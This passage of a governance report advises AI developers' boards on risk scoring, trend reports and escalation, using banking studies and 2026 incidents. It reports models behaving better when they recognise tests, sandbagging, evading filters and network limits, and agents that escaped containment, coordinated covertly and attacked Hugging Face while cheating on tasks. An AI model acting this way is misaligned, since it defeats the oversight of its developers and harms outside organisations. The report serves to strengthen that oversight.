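A bank's risk estimates also fell when its own capital fell, so a lasting difference in how much banks worry about risk cannot explain the link between capital and estimates. The comparison shows that the banks with most to gain tended to give lower estimates, but not which bank's estimate was correct. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), the published version, retains the main finding.

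*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) compares banks' forecasts with their later trading losses. Each bank had to state a daily loss that it expected to exceed on only one trading day in 100. With about 63 trading days in a quarter, a bank with accurate forecasts would exceed its figure 0.63 times a quarter. The average across 497 quarterly reports from large American, European and Canadian banks was 0.54, so the forecasts looked accurate on average. But after a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation (a typical-sized swing), it exceeded its own figure 1.17 more times in the next quarter. The effect was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most needed reliable reports.

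No formula sets how much capital a developer must hold, but a high risk score can force it to pay for safeguards or delay a product. If developers behave like the banks, directors should be most suspicious of a low score when the company is short of money, behind a rival or close to a launch.

### Why losses do not correct the developer

These studies could detect that banks were understating risk because borrowers default often. In 2008 the German banks had about 51,000 lending relationships under the new rules. If a bank's models put the default rate one percentage point too low across a pool of that size, about 500 more borrowers than predicted will default within a year, revealing the error. Regulators can also compare several banks' estimates for the same borrower, or look at the interest rate a bank charges.

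A developer that puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% when it is really 1% will probably see no catastrophe next year, so it is unlikely to discover its error that way. It usually can't check its estimate against a rival's either, because the rival won't have rated the same unreleased model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that other dangerous industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, which is a poor approach if the first accident could be irreversible or global.

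A developer's actions can show what its staff believe about its risks. If the risk register lists theft of a model as unlikely but the security team has just asked for an emergency budget, the committee should ask which of the two reflects the staff's real opinion. It should ask the same question if executives call a model low-risk but refuse to let most employees use it. Either case may have a good explanation, such as a safeguard that keeps the risk low. The register should then include that explanation, along with an estimate of the risk if the safeguard fails.

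### How little a clean record proves

Executives may answer doubts about a score by pointing out that nothing terrible has happened. Suppose a developer has released ten models without a catastrophe, and that each release carried the same independent chance of causing one. Call that chance *p*. The chance of ten clean releases is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself ten times. A statistician who wants 95% confidence looks for the largest *p* that would still produce such a record at least 5% of the time:

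(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26, or 26%.

Ten releases without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with a risk of catastrophe as high as 26% per release. The table extends the calculation, and its last column assumes that a developer releases a major model about every 110 days.

| Releases without a catastrophe | Highest chance per release that still fits | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
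| 10 | 26% | 3 years |
| 50 | 6% | 15 years |
| 100 | 3% | 30 years |
| 300 | 1% | 90 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 900 years |

The same record also fits a chance of one in a billion, so 26% is not an estimate of the risk. Directors have other reasons to think the true figure is far below 26%, such as the weakness of early models. The low score then has to rest on those reasons, because the record provides little support for it. A developer would need to wait until the next century to show from its record alone that each release carried less than a 1% chance of catastrophe.

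The calculation's assumptions favor the developer. Ten releases that share a safety team and filters are not independent trials. A release can also appear safe only because nobody has misused the model yet. Most importantly, each new model can do more than the one before, so earlier models' safety records are little evidence that the latest is safe. The newsletter writer thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the risk from badly behaved models is rising because their abilities are improving faster than the techniques for controlling them, and that the absence of a disaster only modestly offsets this.

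The banks in the study by Begley and colleagues had a similar quiet spell from 2002 to 2006, when their losses exceeded their forecasts an average of 0.09 times a quarter, a seventh of the expected number. From 2007 to 2009 the average was 1.52 times a quarter. A director who had seen only the earlier figures could easily have concluded that the banks' models were too cautious.

### Experts who disagree and models that recognise tests

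Without a useful record of catastrophes, developers rely on expert judgement and tests, and both have serious limits. Schuett cites researchers who fear that AI could cause a global catastrophe and others who think the current risk is low or the danger exaggerated. Researchers also disagree about whether dangerous abilities appear suddenly as models grow, which affects how much warning a developer can expect. A safety team that gives its board a single confident number may therefore be presenting only one side of an unsettled debate.

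Experts can disagree even when they read the same confidential material. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It shared non-public documents with METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the company's report did not adequately support that rating. METR did not show that the risk was high, but a director who saw only the rating would not have known that the argument for it was in dispute.

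When models get nearly every task right, a test can no longer distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. This had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research by August 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company kept its rating for that risk but was noticeably less confident in it.

Testing is also limited because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during an evaluation that it was probably being tested. When they suppressed the model's internal signs of this recognition, it misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests, so its good behaviour in those tests had partly depended on recognising them.

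Suppose a model breaks the rules in 5% of cases when it takes the situation to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, the developer will measure a failure rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the true figure. Running more tests of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

Models can also hide their abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests, which is known as sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. This doesn't show that the model habitually sandbags, but if a model can do so undetected, a low score on a test of dangerous skills is now weaker evidence that the model lacks them.

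Developers can respond by making tests more realistic, examining the model's internal workings, and monitoring its behavior in ordinary use. Monitoring is probably the most useful of these for a board because the model is less likely to act as though it is being tested. But monitoring only covers what the model has had the chance to do so far. It can't show whether a model would misuse a power grid's controls if the model has never had access to them.

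### Anthropic's ratings in 2026

Anthropic publishes more about its own risk judgements than most developers, so outsiders can see how its rating of alignment risk changed. Alignment risk here means the chance that a model contributes to a catastrophe by acting in ways its developer did not intend. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called the risk from the company's models in the summer of 2025 very low, though not fully negligible. Anthropic published it with a review by two other employees and a separate one by METR.

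In February 2026 Anthropic issued its first full assessment, the *Risk Report* (2026). Its case on sabotage relied partly on experience with earlier models, a kind of clean record, and partly on tests before release. Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted version of a related report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 to review (METR, 2026). Between these reports, Anthropic updates its ratings in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with each new model.

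Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, rated alignment risk "very low" for three main reasons: Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, an earlier model with the same rating; it showed no new worrying tendencies; and its ability to act covertly did not make the company less confident than before. Opus 5 also had the best results of any Anthropic model on an automated behaviour audit. In internal use it occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to gain improper access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored.

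Even a rate of 0.01% matters when a company can generate an enormous number of outputs, since ten million outputs would include 1,000 such attempts. Anthropic said the attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task, and it found no sabotage or evasion of oversight. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did some outside testing of the model's alignment and cyber skills. The card also includes Claude's review of the alignment assessment.

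Six days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Claude Mythos 5, had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April. The July rating had used Fable 5 as its point of comparison, and Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same underlying model.

On 14 August, Anthropic's second Risk Report raised the risk rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Anthropic used the new rating in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incident disclosures. The card's summary cites outside testing by METR, but in support of a different finding, so it was not a review of the alignment rating.

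The change in rating suggests that Anthropic was too confident in July. Some of the relevant events had already happened by then, and the new rating took account of what they revealed. The September models may have been more dangerous than Opus 5, but Anthropic did not give that as the reason for the change. Directors should ask which of July's reasons no longer hold, whether any other rating relies on them, and what the company has changed as a result, since a more accurate rating does not by itself reduce the danger.

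Risk labels such as "low" and "very low" carry little information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 called alignment risk very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models, and thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes Anthropic making a similar comparison for Opus 5. Risk can evidently rise without changing the label, as it can within one square of a risk matrix. The label can also change for reasons unrelated to risk. On 25 June, Anthropic corrected an editing mistake in the summary of its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had said "low" where the detailed section said "very low". To a board that tracked only the summary, the risk would have appeared to fall by one grade.

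Directors can check whether Anthropic's risk ratings tend to be too low by looking for a pattern in several years of revisions. One upward revision does not prove it, since even a perfect assessor is sometimes surprised. If assessors use all their evidence fairly, nobody should be able to predict whether the next revision will go up or down. If bad news nearly always raises the ratings and good news rarely lowers them, the company's initial ratings are probably too low. Directors can make this check without waiting for a catastrophe, but they would have to allow for models that really are becoming more dangerous.

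### When the more candid developer looks worse

Anthropic's August report also disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported. According to ai.rud.is, the company retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. The gap had existed for eleven months but could not affect the rating until somebody noticed it.

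Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each have a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and their safeguards have the same ten flaws. Alder's staff spend months looking for flaws, find eight, publish them all and rate the company's risk as moderate. Birch's staff run the usual tests, find two and rate its risk as very low. A journalist who ranks the companies by their own ratings will call Birch safer.

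Since the true risks are equal, this ranking reflects only how hard each company looked for flaws and how much it admitted. Alder may even be the safer company the following year, because it can repair eight flaws and Birch only two. If customers and investors trust the ranking, Alder also loses business for its honesty. Its executives may then decide to look less hard next time, which would make the two companies' scores match but leave both wrong.

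The same thing can happen inside one company. A board that compares the scores of ten risk owners may question and criticize the frankest owner most, and the others will notice. A register full of low-risk ratings might then mean either that the company is safe or that its managers have learned to report the scores the committee likes.

A high score may reflect candour, but it may also come from a company that really is dangerous, or from one that exaggerates a danger to advertise how powerful its models are. A board learns more by asking who discovered each flaw. If outsiders keep finding problems that Birch's own staff missed, its low score reflects a poor search. The comparison would also be fairer if the same outside team ran the same tests on both companies' models.

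Boards can change the incentive as well. Plosser and Santos draw on economic research on self-reporting, which found that people admit a problem only if they expect hiding it to hurt them more. Risk owners should therefore face no penalty for promptly reporting a flaw, but a heavy one if somebody else uncovers a flaw they knew about. The flaw still needs repair, and the higher risk score may delay the launch, but neither should affect the owner's bonus.

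### Why insiders should still do the scoring

A developer should still rate its own risks, because its staff can read the logs, use unreleased models and remember experiments that nearly went wrong. Outsiders depend on them for much of this information. METR could review Anthropic's reports in depth only because the company shared confidential material. An outside evaluator might never have learned that the filters were off for contractors.

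Behn and colleagues found that the models banks used under the new rules predicted which borrowers would default better than the banks' other models did, but underestimated the overall level of risk. The insiders' knowledge was useful, but their estimates needed correcting for their interests. A board can try to use its staff's knowledge while limiting the influence of their interests by controlling how they produce the score.

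Before a test or a release, assessors should write down what they expect and what result would make them change the rating. They cannot usefully forecast catastrophes, so they should forecast smaller, more frequent events, such as whether anyone will get past a certain filter within 90 days. The company can then score each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. If someone gets past the filter, an assessor who gave it a 5% chance scores 0.90 and one who gave it 60% scores 0.16. A single event proves little, but after several dozen the committee will know whose forecasts to trust less. Skill at forecasting broken filters may not carry over to forecasting disasters, but if an assessor is regularly too optimistic about filters, the board has good reason to doubt that assessor's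 ratings of catastrophic risks too.

An employee who disagrees with a risk rating should be able to explain why in writing, and the directors should receive that explanation unedited alongside the rating. Anthropic did something close to this in 2025 when it published two reviews with its pilot report. Directors will not always be able to tell who is right, but they can ask both sides what evidence would settle the matter and whether the company could collect it before the release. If no one ever dissents, the chair should find out whether staff agree with the ratings or think disagreeing would hurt their careers.

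Several people should score each risk before they see one another's answers, and at least some of them should not know the planned launch date. Plosser and Santos warn that banks may report what they expect other banks to say instead of what they believe, and colleagues in a meeting can easily do the same. The board should see the whole range of scores. If three assessors put the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 1% and 5%, the average of about 2% doesn't show that the highest estimate is fifty times the lowest. Over time, the company can compare each person's scores with the group's median, as Plosser and Santos did with the banks, and see whether the people who usually score below it are the ones who gain from a launch.

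When assessors score risks without seeing each other's scores, their agreement is reassuring only if they used different evidence. Three people who all rely on a test that the model recognises as a test will probably agree and all be wrong. At least one assessor should therefore use other evidence, such as records of the model's real use or an outside team's results, and should tell the committee which dangers this evidence could not have revealed.

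## Trend reports and urgent warnings to the board

At an AI developer, even an honest, well-informed risk score can go out of date before the committee meets again. Directors can learn about the change through trend reports or escalation. A trend report is a regular paper showing how a measurement has moved over several periods and how close it is to the board's limit. Escalation means warning someone with the authority to act, without waiting for the next meeting.

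The retailer's audit committee read a trend report that showed a score of ten and an arrow indicating no change. If the security team had caught criminals copying customer records in July, somebody would have had to telephone the committee, because the September report would have come far too late.

Staff can and should spend weeks checking a trend report, because directors will compare it with the previous one. An urgent warning has to go out while the facts are still incomplete, so some warnings will turn out to be wrong. A company that holds warnings to the same standard of proof as trend reports will send them too late.

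### Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened, such as the number of customer records stolen last year. A leading indicator tends to change before the harm does, such as the number of urgent software fixes that staff have not yet made. Lagging indicators are easier to trust, but for a catastrophe they stay at zero until it is too late to prevent it, so an AI developer's board has to rely mostly on leading ones. Each leading indicator depends on a theory about what comes before a disaster. If the theory is wrong, the indicator can improve while the danger grows.

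Near misses are often the best compromise. If an agent reaches the internet from a test environment that should have kept it offline, but does no damage, the company has hard evidence that a safeguard failed and some warning of what could follow. Near misses also happen often enough to be worth counting. But staff have to notice and report them, so a falling count may only mean that people have stopped looking.

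### The Texas City refinery explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower while restarting it. Flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. BP then set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The Baker Panel published its report in January 2007.

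The panel distinguished personal safety, which concerns falls, cuts and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. BP had judged both mainly by injury rates, and the panel concluded that it had mistaken improving rates for a sign that its plants were safe. Gloves and handrails prevent many injuries, but they don't fix a faulty level gauge on a tower full of fuel. Even if BP's directors had audited every injury figure and found no errors, they could still have been unaware that an explosion was becoming more likely.

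The panel also found that each refinery reported its own results, but staff combined them at higher levels, so senior executives could not tell from the formal reports how any one refinery was doing. Workers at the plant knew more. Consultants who surveyed them shortly before the explosion reported an exceptional degree of fear of a catastrophe, according to the US Chemical Safety Board, the federal body that investigated the explosion.

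The panel recommended that BP track leading and lagging indicators for process safety, and that an independent monitor report to the board on BP's progress for at least five years.

### The injury rate at an AI developer

An AI developer's nearest equivalent to the injury rate is a measure of everyday harm from its public products, such as how often a chatbot gives an answer that breaks company policy. These figures matter, and a developer can improve them quickly because it has millions of conversations to learn from. But they are weak evidence of whether an unreleased model could break out of a test.

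A model can behave much worse without the protections in the public product, as OpenAI found after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI later tested how readily a model would compromise the surrounding computer systems during the same kind of evaluation. In its technical report on the incident, it wrote that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. Figures from the public product could therefore have looked excellent while agents without those protections were attacking another company.

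The equivalent of process safety figures would cover the places where a developer trains and tests its most capable models. A committee could ask how many times agents gained access they were not supposed to have, how long known flaws in the test environment go unfixed, and what share of internal runs the company monitors. That last figure would have been very low for at least one important safeguard in the evaluations that led to the attack. Not For Private Gain quotes OpenAI's admission that the monitors reading a model's written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

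Some useful trends appeared only in hindsight. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. OpenAI found this by reviewing old records with improved monitors. It also found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the attack came from those 198. Agents that could not complete their task honestly kept looking for ways to cheat. The number of tasks that no model had solved would have been easy to collect as a leading indicator, although its importance is much clearer now than it would have been in June.

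Directors should see figures for internal models separately from figures for public products. If staff combine them, the enormous number of harmless customer conversations will hide a serious problem with an internal model, much as BP's combined figures hid the condition of individual refineries.

### Paired thresholds

A trend report can also mislead if it shows risks and safeguards separately. Campos and colleagues pair them, so that once a key risk indicator crosses a threshold, a key control indicator must reach a set level, or development stops until it does.

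Suppose a developer's board will accept at most a 1% chance a year that criminals use its model to cause over $500 million in damage. The key risk indicator is the model's score on a test of hacking skill. The key control indicator is the share of criminal groups that the company's safeguards stop. The company's analysts estimate that 20 groups a year will seriously attempt an attack on this scale, and that a group's chance of success rises with the model's skill. The numbers in this table are invented.

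| Score on the hacking test | Chance that one group succeeds without safeguards | Expected successes a year without safeguards | Share of groups that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.04% | 0.008 | None |
| 60% | 0.5% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 80% | 2% | 0.4 | 97.5% |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. For example, with a model that scores 60%, the company expects 0.1 successful attacks a year. That is ten times what the board will accept, so the safeguards must stop nine out of ten groups.

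In June the developer's best model scores 60% and the safeguards stop 93% of groups. The remaining risk is 0.1 × 7%, or 0.7% a year, which is within the 1% limit. By September a new model scores 80% and the safeguards stop 95%. The remaining risk is now 0.4 × 5%, or 2% a year, nearly three times June's figure and twice the limit, even though an ordinary trend report would show the safeguards improving. The company must strengthen the safeguards to 97.5%, restrict who can use the model's hacking skills, or hold the model back.

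The required level of safeguards can change even if the model does not. Campos and colleagues also recommend watching for changes outside the company, such as growing use of language models in cybercrime. If the number of groups doubled to 40, the safeguards for the September model would have to stop 98.75% of them.

As its control indicator, the company should measure how many determined groups it stops, not how many requests. A filter that blocks 95% of dangerous requests can seem to meet the September figure, but a group that can make ten independent attempts has a 40% chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.95^10). The company also needs a second control, against theft of the model, because thieves could run a stolen copy without the filters.

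The second column contains the least certain figures. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts estimate a probability separately, see the group's answers and then revise their own. For instance, the experts might judge which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal group's odds of planting malicious software in a large company rose by ten percentage points. Because their answers could still be far off, the committee should see the remaining risk calculated twice, once with the middle estimate and once with the most pessimistic expert's numbers.

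Before training a larger model, developers can often predict roughly how capable it will be, so the trend report should include a forecast for the next model and the safeguards it would need. A committee told in June to expect a score of 80% would have three months to fund better safeguards.

### How much can change between meetings

Quarterly reports work well for risks that change slowly, but AI capabilities have changed quickly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) measured the length of tasks that models complete 50% of the time, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. That length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, although METR later lowered its results for some recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of a little over four months for the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

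If a capability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, between two quarterly meetings and by a factor of 2^3, or 8, in a year.

| Doubling time | Growth between quarterly meetings | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.0 times | 17 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 3.3 times |

Directors' information is older than their last meeting. If staff close the figures three weeks before each quarterly meeting, the directors' data is sixteen weeks old just before the next one. If the capability doubles every four months, it has by then grown to 1.9 times the level in that data.

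A committee can use the same arithmetic to set a warning line. On a quarterly cycle, a capability that has reached 59% of its threshold (1 divided by 1.7) could cross it before the next meeting, so management should present its plan for the threshold at 59% rather than 95%. With monthly updates, the warning line could rise to 84%. This works only for measures with no upper limit, such as task length, and not for test scores capped at 100%.

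Capability is only a proxy for risk, so a model that can complete tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous. Capability may also barely change for two months, then jump when a new model finishes training. Campos and colleagues recommend repeating tests at fixed intervals and whenever the computing power behind a model has grown by a set amount. The board could likewise receive reports at fixed intervals, with an extra one whenever a much stronger model appears.

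Some measures also become unreliable for the most capable models, which is where a board needs them most. In May 2026 METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks were not long and difficult enough for the strongest models. A graph looks the same whether a test has reached its limit or a capability has stopped improving, so each graph should mark the highest level the test can reliably measure. Once a model reaches that level, the report should give its ability as "at least" that level, and management should either find a harder test or assume that the model has crossed the next threshold.

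### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while the company was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

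OpenAI has published a detailed account of what its staff saw and did:

| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a hacking evaluation and find that agents are using a message board. The on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop. |
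| 5 July | An internal service has failed under heavy agent activity. Responders discover that someone has taken administrator-level control of it, take it offline and start repairs. |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. OpenAI does not notice. |
| 17 July | The day after Hugging Face announces a break-in, OpenAI contacts it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data is safe. |
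| 19 July | Another alert leads to a wider investigation. |
| 20 July | Staff connect OpenAI's agents with the break-in, tell Hugging Face and stop the evaluations. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |

The first sighting came about 46 days before the attack, and the 27 June alert 14 days before. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". There was little time to react once the attack started. Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents did much of the work within 13 hours.

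The advice of 27 June is more understandable than it seems in hindsight. Agents in a hacking evaluation are supposed to hack, so they will set off security alarms, and on-call staff probably learn to treat most of these alarms as harmless. But an agent that really is escaping will set off the same alarms. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff "advised" that stopping was unnecessary, so it is unclear whether anyone more senior made the decision.

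The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then responders knew that someone had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses it knew about and told the software's maker about a flaw. But the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand how much the communication between agents mattered. Another team had already seen some of that communication in May, and responders had found it again in June. In its account of the restart, OpenAI does not name any person or committee that approved it.

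*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation carried by DT Next, describes emails in which two employees told top executives, months before the attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The Times had seen messages from the exchange but also relied on unnamed employees. An OpenAI spokesman said the company took any security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues.

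### What the board knew

The sequence from first sighting to public disclosure lasted 56 days. A committee that met in mid-May and mid-August would have had no scheduled chance to hear about any of it, so directors could have learned of the danger in time only if someone had escalated it.

It is not publicly known whether anyone did. When OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, it said that the Safety and Security Committee, part of its non-profit board with the power to delay releases, was overseeing its review (OpenAI (2026)). The technical report adds that response teams regularly briefed executives after identifying the scope of the attack. Neither statement shows what directors knew in May or June. Not For Private Gain wrote in September that the public did not know whether the committee had heard about the earlier containment failures, and asked OpenAI to disclose how it had kept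 the committee informed.

METR's investigation does not settle the question either. OpenAI set the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and METR concentrated on the last week. The investigation did not cover the training incidents in May or OpenAI's own investigation process, so the public record of who knew what comes mostly from OpenAI.

Public authorities may find out more. Karl Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that Delaware's Department of Justice had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a broader inquiry into incidents involving its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. By mid-November, Bonta had sued OpenAI. He alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI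 chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough supervision, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court.

### Which events should reach directors within hours

OpenAI has since made its rules for staff much stricter. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and if the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, an evaluation like the one on 27 June, which continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous, should stop unless someone can show that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working out which behaviours require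 escalation and who may pause an activity or approve restarting it. The protocol, as OpenAI describes it, sets no deadline for telling directors.

A board needs its own list. An event belongs on it if the harm could become much worse, or impossible to undo, before the next meeting. It also belongs there if management faces a decision that it should not take alone, because stopping would cost the company money or delay a launch. The events of 2026 and the paired thresholds suggest at least these:

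- an agent gets past a barrier meant to contain it, for the first time or in a new way, even if it does no damage;
- a model crosses a key risk threshold while the paired safeguard is below its required level, and work on the model continues;
- management wants to restart work after a containment failure, or an executive overrules a recommendation to stop;
- staff find that a safeguard against catastrophic misuse has been off or ineffective, as Anthropic's weapons filters were for its contractors;
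- someone steals a model's weights, or the company has good reason to suspect it;
- a model contributes to serious harm outside the company, or to an incident that the company must report to a public authority.

Four hours is a reasonable deadline for most of these warnings. A 24-hour deadline would have been too long in July, when agents did so much in 13 hours. Directors should hear about a proposed restart before it happens. If the company has to alert a public authority, its directors should know no later than the authority does.

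The list deliberately describes facts that staff can observe. In May, OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet without permission, but the leaders who needed to know did not learn how significant this was. A rule to escalate "serious alignment concerns" might have produced no warning, but a rule to report any unauthorised internet access would have required one that day.

To avoid overwhelming directors with alerts, the board could ask for an immediate warning only about the first event of each kind, and have staff count the repeats in a monthly trend report. Repeats could be frequent. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee who said that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and OpenAI describes cheating by models as a common problem. If the count doubles in a month, staff should send the board another immediate warning. Even 20 false alarms a year, at half an hour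 each, would take only ten hours of the committee chair's time.

Directors shouldn't try to judge a security alert themselves, which answers another objection that part-time directors cannot do so in the middle of the night. Staff should already have paused the activity under their own rules. The warning can be four sentences long, because the chair only has to confirm that the activity has stopped, ask who will decide whether to resume it, and convene the committee if that person has an interest in a launch going ahead.

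The head of safety or security should be able to send an urgent warning directly to the chair, with a copy to the chief executive but without needing anyone's approval. The board gains little from a warning system if every warning has to pass through the executive whose product it might delay.

People also have to feel safe enough to send an urgent warning. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information and did not link the dismissals to the incident. The three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model, and wrote that the company's handling of their dismissals was making colleagues afraid to speak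 up.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the effect on other staff could be the same either way. Campos and colleagues point to aviation's "just culture", in which people can report problems without fear of retaliation. A board can protect something similar by having its own lawyer review the case before the company dismisses anyone who has recently raised a safety concern. It should also check whether warnings drop suddenly in the months after such a dismissal, since a drop is more likely to mean that staff are afraid to report problems than that the company has become safer.

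The company should test the whole urgent-warning route to the board at least twice a year. Someone outside the safety team could stage a containment failure without telling the on-call staff, then measure how long they take to stop the test run and to phone the board chair. The next trend report should include both times as key control indicators.

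## Committee challenge and the power to stop a release

Trend reports and urgent warnings protect people only if the directors who receive them can change what the company does next. Often, an executive presents a paper, two or three directors ask for clarification but don't try to change the company's plans, and the minutes record that the committee "noted" the paper.

### Challenge, briefing and managing

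Directors challenge management when they ask questions that could change a decision. The retailer's director did this by asking whether the repair figure covered the newly bought online shop, and the answer led to a higher risk score and more engineers. Asking how encryption works might have taught the director something useful, but a meeting with only questions like that is a briefing, because the company would carry on as before.

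Whether a committee can challenge a release or is only briefed on it often depends on when it sees the test results. Suppose a developer has told its customers that a new model will launch on Thursday. If the committee first sees the results on Tuesday, it is only being briefed, even if it asks sharp questions, because nobody in the room expects the date to move. The same questions could have delayed the launch if the committee had asked them three weeks earlier.

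Directors can also go too far and start managing. They may reasonably refuse to approve a release until a filter stops a certain kind of attack. If they also tell the engineers how to rebuild the filter, their instructions will probably be poor, and they will find it harder to judge a design that is partly theirs.

Challenge is hard to measure from outside. A committee that never delays a release may be approving whatever managers propose, or managers may anticipate its questions and fix the problems before they write the release paper. The board can check by reviewing a year of release papers and counting how often a director's question led to a new test, a condition or a later date. It shouldn't set a target for that number, since a committee could easily meet one with trivial conditions.

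### What directors need in order to challenge

A committee needs several things before its questions can change a decision about a dangerous model:

- **Unfiltered information.** Directors should be able to see the test results behind the summary and talk to the head of safety without other executives present.
- **Expertise.** At least one member must be able to tell whether a test measures what management claims it does.
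- **Time.** At two minutes a page, a 300-page pack takes ten hours to read, so a director who gets it on Friday for a Monday meeting will skim it.
- **Staff.** Someone who works for the committee, and not for the executives, has to check figures and chase unanswered questions between meetings.
- **Independence.** A director who profits from the launch, or whose own company needs the developer's goodwill, has a reason to stay quiet.
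- **Authority.** The committee must be able to hold a model back, not just advise against releasing it.

A weakness in one of these six can cancel out strength in the others. An expert committee without authority can only advise, and a committee that has a veto but gets poor information will either approve everything or block releases at random. Staff are probably the cheapest of the six to supply, since three or four analysts would cost a large developer almost nothing compared with one training run.

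### Evidence from banks

Some of the best evidence on whether such arrangements reduce risk comes from banks, though the studies seem at first to disagree. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, 2013) introduces an index of how strong and independent the risk function was at more than 70 large American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. Most of the index covers the chief risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether that person is a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. The rest covers the board's risk committee, including how often it meets and whether it has an independent director with banking experience.

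Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk, the danger of very large losses, as the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored higher on the index had lower tail risk the next year. Those that scored well before the 2008 crisis also had fewer bad loans and better share returns during it.

*Corporate Governance in the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* (2012), by David Erkens, Mingyi Hung and Pedro Matos, compared 296 financial companies in 30 countries and found that those with more independent boards had worse share returns during the crisis.

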